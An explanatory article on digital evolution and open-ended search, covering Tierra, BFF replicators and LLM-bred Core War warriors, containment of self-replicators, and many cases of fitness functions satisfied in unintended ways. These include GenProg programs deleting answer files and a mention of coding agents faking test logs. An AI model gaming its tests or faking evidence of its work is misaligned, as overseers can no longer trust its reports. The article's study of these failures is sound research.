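# Unexpected behavior and safety practice in artificial life and open-ended AI research

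## How evolution runs in a computer and why its results surprise its programmers

Artificial life is the study of life-like processes in artificial systems, chiefly software and software-controlled robots. Much of the field relies on digital evolution, in which copying, random change and selection act on programs or data in a computer. Engineers use it to find designs, and biologists use it to run evolution experiments more easily than they could with living organisms. Since the early 1990s, the people who run these systems have also repeatedly reported surprising results that obey every rule in the code but defeat the purpose of those rules. Developers of AI agents built on language models now report such results too.

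Evolution can run in a computer because it needs no particular material. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named three conditions for it (replication, variation and differential fitness), and none of them depends on DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, explains how each condition translates into code. Replication means copying a data structure, the digital genome, in memory. Variation means changing some elements of the copy at random. Differential fitness comes from any rule or circumstance that lets some genomes leave more copies than others. A program that repeats these steps is an evolutionary algorithm.

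### One generation of a walking robot

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) bred controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Each hip turns in two directions, each knee bends in one, and the robot senses only whether each foot touches the ground. A small neural network turns those two signals into requested joint angles. Each genome lists a network's nodes, connections and connection strengths, and the population holds 500 genomes.

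A generation begins when the program builds a network from each genome, uses it to control a robot, and runs a physics simulation for 15 simulated seconds or until the robot falls. The program then computes a score from the distance between the robot's starting and final positions. The formula for this score is called the fitness function, and the program uses the score to choose parents, favoring high scorers. A child's genome is a copy of one parent's or a mixture of two (crossover). The program then mutates it by slightly changing connection strengths, sometimes adding a connection, and more rarely adding a node. The children enter the population, and the cycle starts again. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes the same cycle for several hundred simulated animals at a time, whose genes also contained instructions for growing their bodies.

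The programmer supplies a body, physical laws and a scoring formula, but no instructions for walking. The rest comes from mutation and the comparison of scores. In early generations almost every robot falls over, so the robots whose falls score highest become the parents. A rhythmic leg movement that might develop into a gait gets no credit if it makes the robot fall sooner.

### Selection with and without a target

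A fitness function scores each organism so that the best can be bred, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest animals. Other systems have no such score. Their digital organisms compete for something scarce, such as processor time to copy themselves or memory to hold the copy, and whatever copies itself successfully remains. The best-known case is Tierra, a world of self-copying programs from the early 1990s. Lehman and colleagues note that engineers mostly use fitness functions, while researchers who study evolution itself often prefer competition. Unlike a fitness function, competition sets no goal that evolution could miss, but any restriction the experimenter imposes becomes part of the environment, and selection favors organisms that reproduce despite it.

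Competition of this kind is the original model for open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and useful things with no final target. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses the term for any such search, evolutionary or not, and contrasts it with directed search, which adjusts a system toward one formal objective. The paper also distinguishes the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter hopes for, from the explicit incentives, which are the pressures the code actually applies. In directed search, the incentives are usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the experimenter has to guess which incentives will lead to the hoped-for result. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was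 one product among millions. Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms, which would learn how to produce general AI, relies on a similar guess.

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, replaces the fitness score with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behavior is. The programmer decides what counts as behavior; for a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the point where it ended its run. The program averages the distance from that point to the 15 nearest end points of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. Robots that end in rarely visited areas become parents. Dropping the goal is meant to avoid a problem called deception. If a maze has dead ends close to the exit, a score for closeness to the exit favors robots that stop in those dead ends. In a hard maze of this kind, search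 by fitness succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. The gap was smaller for the walking robot, which averaged 4.04 meters with novelty search and 2.88 with the distance score. The method depends on a world that limits what a robot can do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's walls, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for search by fitness.

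MAP-Elites keeps the score but only lets similar candidates compete with one another. Mouret and Clune (2015) explain it with robot design in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The programmer picks a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight, then divides each feature's range into intervals to form a grid. The program creates some random robots and places each in the cell for its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the genome there, simulates the child, and measures its speed, height and weight. The child takes the cell that matches its own features if that cell is empty or if the child is faster than the occupant, which the program then discards. The result is the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. Some cells stay empty because such a robot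 is physically impossible or because the search never found one. A child may land far from its parent's cell, so the best short robot may descend from a mediocre tall one. The method takes a lot of computing time. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that it needs a great many fitness evaluations.

### A formal definition of open-endedness

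"New and useful things" is too vague for a theorem or a test. Later writers on safety have adopted the definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that researchers at Google DeepMind presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers argue that any AI able to outdo humans across a wide range of tasks must be open-ended, and that large pretrained models make such systems feasible.

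Their definition needs a system that puts out a sequence of artifacts (designs, programs, game strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. After watching the first t artifacts the observer has a model, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that model on some later artifact T. E stands for the average over chance events in the system. The system is novel if for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ such that

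E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: let the observer stop learning at any moment, and pick any future artifact, however hard to predict. A harder one lies beyond it. The system is learnable if, for every artifact T and any two earlier moments t and t′, with t′ the later of the two,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

That is, more history always lowers the error on a given future artifact. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

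Novelty and learnability each exclude something that the other allows. A television showing random static is learnable, since a viewer gradually works out the statistics of the noise, but after that no frame is harder to predict than any other, so it fails the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching the set to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may bring novelty, but the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues offer a research laboratory as an example that meets both conditions. A student who knows Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, yet reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones.

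Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, produces nothing novel for an imaginary observer who already knows perfect play, and an average human player eventually can't learn any more from it. AdA, an agent trained on a vast set of simulated tasks, gains new abilities for about a month of training and then levels off, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended only over that period. They also require the observer to fix the measure of error before seeing the system, because otherwise the observer could ignore its output and invent something more interesting.

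Researchers still disagree about the definition. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, adopt it because it suits machine learning, but they say no single definition captures the whole idea and list alternatives that emphasize growing diversity and complexity, or continual exploration without an end goal. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce novel and learnable behavior forever without getting better at anything.

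Their alternative applies to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. For each level of reward, they consider the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions that earn it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep reaching rewards for which that minimum grows in proportion to time. An environment with ten actions can never qualify, however much there is to learn about it, because picking the best action takes no more information than naming one of ten. One environment that qualifies offers infinitely many switches, each with an unknown and usually negative value, so there is always another good switch to find.

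The objection is sound because neither inequality refers to performance. Neither refers to harm, either. But the replacement definition requires a reward, and a world where organisms only compete for memory has none. For such worlds, the definition by Hughes and colleagues is still more usable.

### Specification exploits and Goodhart's law

A fitness function stands in for a goal that the programmer cannot fully write down. A specification exploit is a solution that satisfies the stated score or rule but defeats its purpose. Some authors call this "reward hacking" or "objective hacking". Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt repeatedly. If the solution relies on an error in the simulated world or the software around it, it is a simulator exploit.

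Evolution exploits loopholes without any cunning. Mutations arise regardless of what the programmer wants, and selection compares only scores, so a robot that scores well by falling forward leaves as many offspring as one that gets the same score by walking. The loophole often has the advantage, because it takes less machinery than the intended skill and random changes reach it sooner. Lehman and colleagues think this gap between what people meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common source of surprise in their field.

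The general principle is older than most of the examples. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from that version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

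*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which apply directly to the walking robot. In regressional Goodhart, the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the top scorer is partly lucky and will do slightly worse at the goal than its score suggests. Extremal Goodhart is worse because the correlation itself may fail. Distance covered may track walking ability quite well among ordinary robots, but not among the extraordinary ones that strong selection favors. This failure may not show up under weak selection.

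*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimization as keeping only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold and checking how well the remaining candidates meet the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy between score and goal, meaning how often enormous discrepancies occur. If they are rare enough compared with enormous real successes, further optimization stays useful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). As they become more common, pushing the score higher becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then makes the true result worse (strong Goodhart). A single simulator flaw that produces gigantic scores is a discrepancy of the dangerous kind. The model fits evolution only in part, because a cutoff filters a fixed pool of candidates, whereas an evolutionary algorithm breeds new ones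 from the survivors, so one lucky exploit can fill the population with its descendants.

### Why an algorithm can surprise its author

An algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions, but the person who wrote it cannot always foresee its results. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property (leaving aside properties that all programs share or all lack). Lehman and Stanley cite Rice for the point that in general one has to run an algorithm to learn its outcome.

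The theorem is less relevant here than it first appears, because it concerns all possible programs, and an evolutionary run with a fixed number of generations always stops. Anyone can find out how it ends by running it, and can reproduce the result by reusing the same random numbers. But the programmer has no shortcut for predicting that result. In the hard maze, novelty search took about 35,000 simulated trials on average to produce a robot that reached the goal, and the choice of parents at each point depended on the trials before it. Predicting the winner on paper would require working through all of that arithmetic, including collisions with walls.

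Lehman and colleagues define a surprising outcome as one that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, whether the expectation came from intuition, experience or theory. Readers who already know the outcome are poor judges of how surprising it was because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. To prevent the punctured vacuum bag, the programmer would have had to think of it beforehand, along with every other loophole that might have turned up and did not. Rewarding a clean floor instead seems an obvious choice once a reader has heard about the bag.

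Open-ended systems invite the same misjudgment. Hughes and colleagues say their definition formalizes a remark by the researcher Lisa Soros, that observers of such a system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Their learnability condition requires results to make sense in retrospect, and those are the results that hindsight makes seem obvious. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this, and argue that experimenters can report reliably on their own surprise. That is fair as far as whether they felt surprised, but whether a more careful programmer would have seen the result coming has to be judged case by case.

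## Self-replicating programs and how they were contained, from 1990

Programmers had programs compete for a computer's memory before anyone made such programs evolve. In Core War, a game from 1984, players write short programs called warriors in Redcode, a simple language similar to machine code, and load them into a simulated computer. The computer's memory, called the core, is a ring of typically 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator executes one instruction for each warrior in turn, and the last warrior still running wins. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tactics. Bombers scatter copies of DAT, an instruction that ends any process that executes it. Replicators copy their own code to several places, and scanners search for opponents before attacking. The core does not separate code from data, so any warrior can overwrite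 any cell.

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs that would evolve as well as copy themselves. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), published in the proceedings of the second Artificial Life conference, he describes Core War programs, viruses and worms as capable of replication but "fortunately, not evolution". Almost any random change breaks a program written in an ordinary machine language. Ray counted about 10^11 instructions in some versions of Redcode, the Core War language, by including the numbers and addressing modes that go with the ten basic ones. Core War programs also tend to destroy one another on contact. Ray designed his own computer, Tierra, to address both problems.

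### How Tierra works

Tierra (Spanish for Earth) is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer nobody has built. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, has 60,000 bytes, each with room for one instruction. The machine language has 32 instructions, none of which includes a number, so programs build the numbers they need by flipping and shifting bits.

Because the instructions contain no numbers, a jump cannot give the address of its destination. Ray borrowed a substitute from molecular biology, where proteins with complementary shapes bind to each other. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing and serve as the digits 0 and 1. A jump is followed by a short pattern of these digits, called a template, such as 0001. The machine searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, in this case 1110, and continues from there. Ray generally limited the search to 200–400 instructions.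 If the machine finds no match, it ignores the jump and records an error. The search can extend beyond the program that made the jump.

Each program has its own block of memory that only it can write to, but any program can read or execute code anywhere. Each also has its own simulated processor, which runs in short turns. Turns of equal length favor small programs, because they need fewer instructions to copy themselves. Ray could remove that advantage by making the turns proportional to program size.

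He wrote the first organism, the ancestor, by hand to debug the simulator. It is 80 instructions long, and 48 are the do-nothing digits that make up templates. The ancestor finds the templates at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a block of that size. Its copying routine then fills the block one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the offspring a processor and ends the parent's write access to the block. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 organisms fill the soup to its working limit.

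Ray designed the machine to make errors. It flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed, and it flips a bit in one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also executes some instructions slightly wrongly, for instance by adding two or zero instead of one.

When the soup is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts killing the programs at the top of a queue. New programs enter at the bottom. A program can move up when it causes an error, and down when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. Badly defective programs therefore die early, and the risk of death generally rises with age. The reaper takes away a dead program's memory rights but leaves its code in the soup.

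### Parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters

Ray expected to spend years improving this design. He recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993) that his plans changed on the night of January 3, 1990, when the ancestor first ran freely and other programs began to exploit it. Lehman and colleagues include the episode in their collection because complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. The speed is believable because parasites typically emerge within the first few million instructions, and the laptop Ray used for most of the development executed more than 12 million an hour. He took two years to work out what had happened in those first runs.

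A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the template 1100 and its end with 1110. If a mutation changes the 1100 to 1110, the organism has an end marker in the middle of its body. It then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copying routine. The offspring is a parasite. It cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls the missing routine, the search continues into neighboring programs. If a neighbor within range has the routine, the parasite's processor runs the neighbor's code and copies the parasite.

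The parasite does not damage its host directly, but it competes with the host and has little more than half as much code to copy. As hosts become rare, more of the parasites' calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey. The parasites broke no rule of the machine, because Ray had stopped programs from overwriting each other's code but not from executing it.

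Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Later, a 51-instruction parasite persisted among the resistant hosts. It was a direct descendant of a 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length and none could invade, so the extra length alone did not explain its success. Lehman and colleagues describe the general contest between hosts and parasites as one over templates, in which matching templates let a parasite exploit a host, and the host escapes if its templates no longer match.

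Hyperparasites exploited the parasites in turn. One hyperparasite was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 places. When a parasite calls this hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine jumps to the hyperparasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control. The loop measures the hyperparasite again and loads its location and length into the parasite's processor, which copies the hyperparasite from then on. Ray found that hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction.

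The programs that remained were close relatives, and organisms of 61 instructions came to dominate them. Their templates had shrunk from four digits to three, which saved space. They could reproduce only in groups, and Ray called them social. To begin measuring itself, each program jumped to a template at the end of its code instead of the beginning. If a similar program lay just before it in memory, the jump landed at the end of that neighbor, and execution continued into the first program's opening instructions. A cheater of 27 instructions could sit between two of these organisms, capture the processor as it passed, and have itself copied.

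Ray also expected that turning mutation off would stop evolution, but the organisms kept changing. His 1991 paper suggests that parasites were the likely cause, because they copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, though he had not worked out the mechanism. For ecological experiments with parasites, he therefore needed a second restriction, which required every organism to breed true.

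### The virtual machine as containment

Ray gave three reasons for not using a real computer's machine code and considered safety the most urgent. Evolving machine code might turn into a virus or worm that would be hard to eradicate because its genome kept changing. On a virtual machine, he argued, organisms would be "nothing more than data on a real computer", as harmless as a word processor's text file. Second, a virtual machine could be moved to new hardware. Third, real machine languages might be too brittle to support significant evolution at all, which Ray thought could make the other two reasons moot.

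The argument that Tierra is safe has two parts. First, real processors cannot run Tierran code, so a genome copied onto another computer would do nothing there. This follows from the design. Second, the simulator, which does run on the real processor, only updates the soup and the simulated processors. Ray's design gives organisms no instruction for opening a file or contacting another machine, but the simulator is an ordinary C program, so testing is needed to check that it handles every sequence of instructions correctly.

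### Tierra on a network

By 1995 Ray had moved to ATR, a research laboratory in Japan, and wanted to run the organisms in a much larger environment. In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray acknowledges that the original Tierra always settled into permanent stasis after a long period of rich adaptation. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* presents measurements from a run that favored neither large nor small programs, in which the organisms grew longer but no more complex. Ray blamed the uniform soup, where a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly could outcompete anything more elaborate.

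*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995; ATR technical report TR-H-133) describes a plan for volunteers to run Tierra in the background on thousands of connected computers. Organisms would move between the computers in search of spare processor time, perhaps migrating around the planet each day to stay on the night side. Ray hoped this would reward more complex behavior and set off a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animal life that he dated to about 600 million years ago.

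Section 7 of the proposal, "Containment", extends the 1991 argument. An organism could request to send a message or its own genome elsewhere, but only the simulation software, which does not evolve, would access the real network, and it would pass data only to other copies of Tierra. The *Network Tierra FAQ* adds that if an organism requested the address of a machine outside the project, the software would substitute the closest matching address of a participant. Organisms could not access the disk or any memory outside the soup, and the Tierra program itself could not spread, because people had to install it.

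Ray compared this arrangement to electronic mail. He wrote that humans are beyond control and sometimes malicious, yet their messages cause no trouble on the network because the mail program handles them as data. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because data is harmless only if the program that receives it has no flaw the data can exploit. In 1988 the Morris worm had spread partly through such a flaw in Sendmail, a common mail program.

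Tierra also had flaws. In May 1996, Ray's group started a test on four machines with mutation turned on, and it soon crashed with segmentation violations, which occur when a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. Newly added instructions were faulty, and evolving code had used them in ways that earlier tests had not. Nothing escaped, but the virtual machine had failed, and the real computer's memory protection stopped the error. The group patched the faults.

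The proposal had also promised hard limits on communication, to keep mutants from flooding the network. The concern was justified. Organisms could request reports on how busy other machines were, and mutations damaged the code that checked whether a report was recent enough. The mutants kept requesting newer ones, and early in evolution the number of requests rose by two or three orders of magnitude. The group made each request use ten processor cycles instead of one and made it fatal to send another while a reply was unread.

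People were also a risk. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project, and he pointed out that outsiders might take over the reserve's computing power. Ray arranged a trial network for him to experiment with at a workshop, but according to *A network experiment*, he did not want to experiment there. Manor Askenazi later tried to take over the computing power himself, as Ray (1996) describes in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*. He wrote very fast replicators that were meant to displace the wild organisms and then delete themselves, leaving empty soups for programs that did useful work. The attempt failed because the self-deletion evolved away before the takeover was complete. This is limited reassurance, since Askenazi chose not to use the cruder method Ray had suggested, setting up a false node and flooding the network from it.

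Tests on about 140 machines followed in late 1996 and early 1997. In those runs the organisms lost their specialized sensing code and ended up migrating more or less at random. Ray later found a run in which sensing had divided into two tasks, raising the number of "cell types" in an organism from two to three. He also noted that evolving programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. Because the organisms were so simple, their failure to escape the virtual machine is only weak evidence that it would contain more capable ones.

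Ray also planned to let some organisms out. He proposed that people capture promising ones, breed them for useful tasks, and sell the results, after removing their ability to reproduce and mutate before release. Developers might also translate them into code that runs directly on ordinary computers, to make them faster. The 1991 argument no longer applies to translated organisms, so safety depends on the sterilization and on knowing what the code does. Ray thought it would be enough to check their performance without verifying the code, much as an owner judges a guard dog by its behavior.

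### Replicators with no designed ancestor

Tierra and its successor Avida start from a replicator that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random bytes. Most of its experiments use BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal programming language. BFF's ten instructions move two pointers along a tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. Every other byte value does nothing when executed.

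The soup holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the system picks random pairs, joins each pair end to end into one tape, runs it as a single program, and separates the halves again. Code and data share the tape, so a run usually alters both programs. There is no fitness function, and the system never adds or removes a program. A self-replicator is a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself.

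Such replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To see when this happened, the researchers gave each byte a label that recorded its origin and was copied along with it. A soup begins with about 8 million distinct labels. Without a replicator, the number declines gradually to around 3 million, but when a replicator takes over, the number collapses and a few labels dominate. In one case, the researchers used the labels to trace the first replicator to the exact epoch and program where it arose.

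Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that most replicators arise from programs rewriting themselves and each other, citing runs in which replicators appeared without background mutation. A replicator could also be in the initial soup by chance, but that would explain early takeovers better than late ones. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search, and the acknowledgments of *BFF* (2026) credit Vassilis Papadopoulos with raising the question of how quickly replicators arise by chance. The choice of language also matters, as no replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a minimal language in which even the shortest hand-written ones are much longer.

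BFF programs have no input or output and can change only the tape they run on, and the system stops each run after reading 8,192 characters. This is a stricter version of Ray's containment. The researchers also saw replicators arise in the instruction sets of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. They ran the Z80 code in an emulator, but a physical Z80 could also execute it, whereas Tierran code is meaningless outside its virtual machine. The result also weakens Ray's third reason, since random code in a real machine language was more likely to produce replicators than he feared.

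### Core War with a language model

Redcode has become easier to evolve too. Earlier researchers bred warriors through random changes, but mostly succeeded only in small cores. Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the company Sakana AI, use a language model to make the changes. The model receives a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, which it rewrites to try to improve it. The simulator then runs the battles. Within each round, the search uses MAP-Elites, with a grid based on how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it covers. The winner of each round joins the opponents for all later rounds.

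After one round, the warriors that the system had bred against particular opponents could together defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone defeated only about 28 percent. More rounds produced more general warriors, and independent runs converged on similar behavior. Kumar and colleagues also found that a simple statistical model using only a warrior's source code accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in generality, so reading the code can partly replace running the battles.

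An outside program scores and selects these warriors, so unlike Tierra's organisms, they do not control their own evolution. Kumar and colleagues present Core War as a safe place to study such arms races because it runs entirely inside a simulator. The simulator does contain the warriors, but the language model that writes them runs outside it, although in this experiment the model only returns Redcode for the simulator to run. The researchers also propose using the same algorithm to discover real security exploits and defenses, or to design biological viruses and drugs, all of which would function outside the simulator.

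## Fitness functions satisfied in unintended ways, from 1994

Core War warriors are easy to score because the aim is to be the last one running, which the simulator can check directly. Engineers rarely have such a direct score, so they have to use a stand-in, such as speed for walking or passed tests for correct code. The best-known failures happened because the measure gave credit for the wrong thing, the test data contained a shortcut, or the specification left out a constraint that experts took for granted.

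### Measures that gave credit for the wrong thing

In 1994, Karl Sims wanted his block-bodied creatures to walk, crawl or otherwise propel themselves over land, so he scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the first creatures to do well were tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their potential energy into speed. Some also somersaulted, which carried them farther. The trick is obvious to anyone who watches the creatures move, and Sims inspected the most successful ones from each run.

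Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse before scoring began. He switched off friction and muscle forces and ran the simulation until the center of mass stopped sinking, so tall creatures could no longer score by falling over. Later runs produced creatures that shuffled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms. The swimming score had similar safeguards. Sims measured distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles earned little. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so a single push at the start was not enough. He released some of the unexpected cheats as a video of "bloopers". Some other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics, which falling over did not require.

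Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague built on this work with a different simulator. He wanted creatures that could jump as high as possible, and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall, motionless tower whose center of gravity was high from the start.

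Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, which gave a motionless tower no credit. Some extremely tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better. Watching them showed that they were not jumping, although their scores alone looked like a success. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A longer pole can swing its foot higher, so the new score still favored tall bodies.

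Lehman and colleagues do not report a third score that solved the problem. In 1994, Sims had scored jumping differently, by the height of whichever part of the creature was lowest at each moment. A somersaulting pole would earn less under that rule because its head comes down as its foot goes up, though it might still gain something by lifting its foot before its head landed.

Software repair has produced many more of these failures. GenProg evolves fixes for faulty programs, given their source code and a set of tests. According to the project's web page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, each candidate is a sequence of edits to that code. A candidate's fitness depends on how many tests it passes, and the search stops when one passes them all.

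MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes sorted incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the numbers that went in. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, says in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) that additional tests led to a better repair.

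In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the code and found that these programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the stored files when it ran, and the scoring function gave full marks whenever the files were missing. Every other candidate then received a perfect score too, so selection no longer favored good programs over bad ones. Coding agents built on language models have since corrupted the evidence in a similar way, by faking test logs.

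To stop candidate programs from running forever, the experimenters limited how much processor time each could use. The programs that slept evaded this limit by having the operating system suspend them indefinitely. A suspended program uses no processor time, so they never reached the limit, but they never finished either. A limit on elapsed time, which the experimenters had meant to restrict, would have caught them.

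Sometimes the mistake was in how two pieces of software worked together. Weimer describes tests of PHP, a programming language, in which GenProg and PHP's own testing software had different ways of reading the number that a program returns when it ends. As a result, a program that always crashed passed the tests. Each piece of software could look correct on its own, so checking them separately might not have revealed the problem.

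### Test data that contained a shortcut

Even a correctly calculated score can mislead if the test cases make the task easier than it looks. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They needed networks that could learn during their own lifetimes, so their simulated agents met the same objects several times and were rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The experimenters randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the genome.

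Some networks did well with almost no connections or internal neurons. They ignored most of their sensory input, including the information needed to recognize an object. This made the researchers suspicious, and they found that food and poison had always alternated. A network only had to reverse its most recent result, eating one object and refusing the next. The researchers had randomized which objects were poisonous but not the order in which food and poison appeared. Randomizing the order too solved the problem.

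GenProg's first repair of a web server failed for a similar reason. The server, nullhttpd, had a flaw in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site, and attackers could exploit the flaw remotely. Weimer recalls that the team supplied five tests of normal behavior, such as requesting the home page. None of them required POST to work, so GenProg removed it. The attack no longer worked and all five tests passed, but the server had lost a feature its users needed. According to Weimer, adding a sixth test was enough for GenProg to produce a high-quality repair.

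Both failures came from gaps in the tests. In the food experiment, every trial fitted the same pattern, and in the web-server repair, the tests of normal behavior omitted an entire feature. A human programmer would know without a test that a repaired server should still accept data, but the fitness function did not encode that knowledge.

### Constraints that experts left unsaid

The lens over 20 meters thick came from a contest problem called the monochromatic quartet. Organizers of the 1990 International Lens Design Conference asked for the best lens made of four pieces of one kind of glass. Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN* gives the main requirements as a focal length of 100 mm, a speed of f/3 and a field of 15 degrees. The conference received 44 designs, and the top five were essentially the same, so some people speculated that nobody could do better.

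*Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) compared lens systems designed by people with one designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The measure was the size of the blurred spot that each design makes from a point of light. The best human design had a spot of 0.00218 mm. The evolved design had a spot of 0.00167 mm, which is 23 percent smaller, but the lens system was 23 meters long. Gagné and colleagues noted the length on a slide, with an exclamation mark. Their written entry for a contest on results that compete with human work presented the design as significantly better than the human ones and did not mention its length.

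Lehman and colleagues say the evolved design was better by a factor of two and that one of its lenses was over 20 meters thick. The thickness is consistent with a system 23 meters long, but the factor of two does not match the spot sizes. *Monochromatic quartet explained*, a conference paper from 1992, acknowledges that one of the human solutions may not be practical, but notes that the contest did not require a practical lens. The evolved lens was therefore a legitimate answer to the contest, and its impracticality would have mattered only to someone who wanted to build it.

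In a second lens problem, the engineers did state the practical limits. A client needed an imaging system with no more than 44 mm between the first lens and the detector, and also limited the size and number of lenses. Experts spent about 40 hours on a design. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) reports that an evolved lens met the specification and scored almost twice as well as theirs, but the score assumed perfect manufacturing. In simulations of 20 copies of each design with small random errors in thickness, alignment and glass, the average blur grew by 300 percent for the human design and 850 percent for the evolved one. Ninety percent of lenses made to the human design would have a blur spot below 32 micrometers, compared with 63 micrometers for the evolved design.

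The optical designer knew from experience to avoid fragile shapes but had not written down a rule against them. Thibault and colleagues suggest adding sensitivity to manufacturing errors as another objective. This is feasible because the algorithm had already optimized quality and cost together, but they did not test it in this study.

William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the fitness function rewarded low energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team questioned why the model had allowed it. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists corrected the model,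 but the next search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

This case also counts as a simulator exploit, because the energy model gave wrong answers for impossible arrangements. It belongs with the lenses because a physicist preparing arrangements by hand would never give the model one with two atoms in the same place, and its previous tests had evidently not covered such cases.

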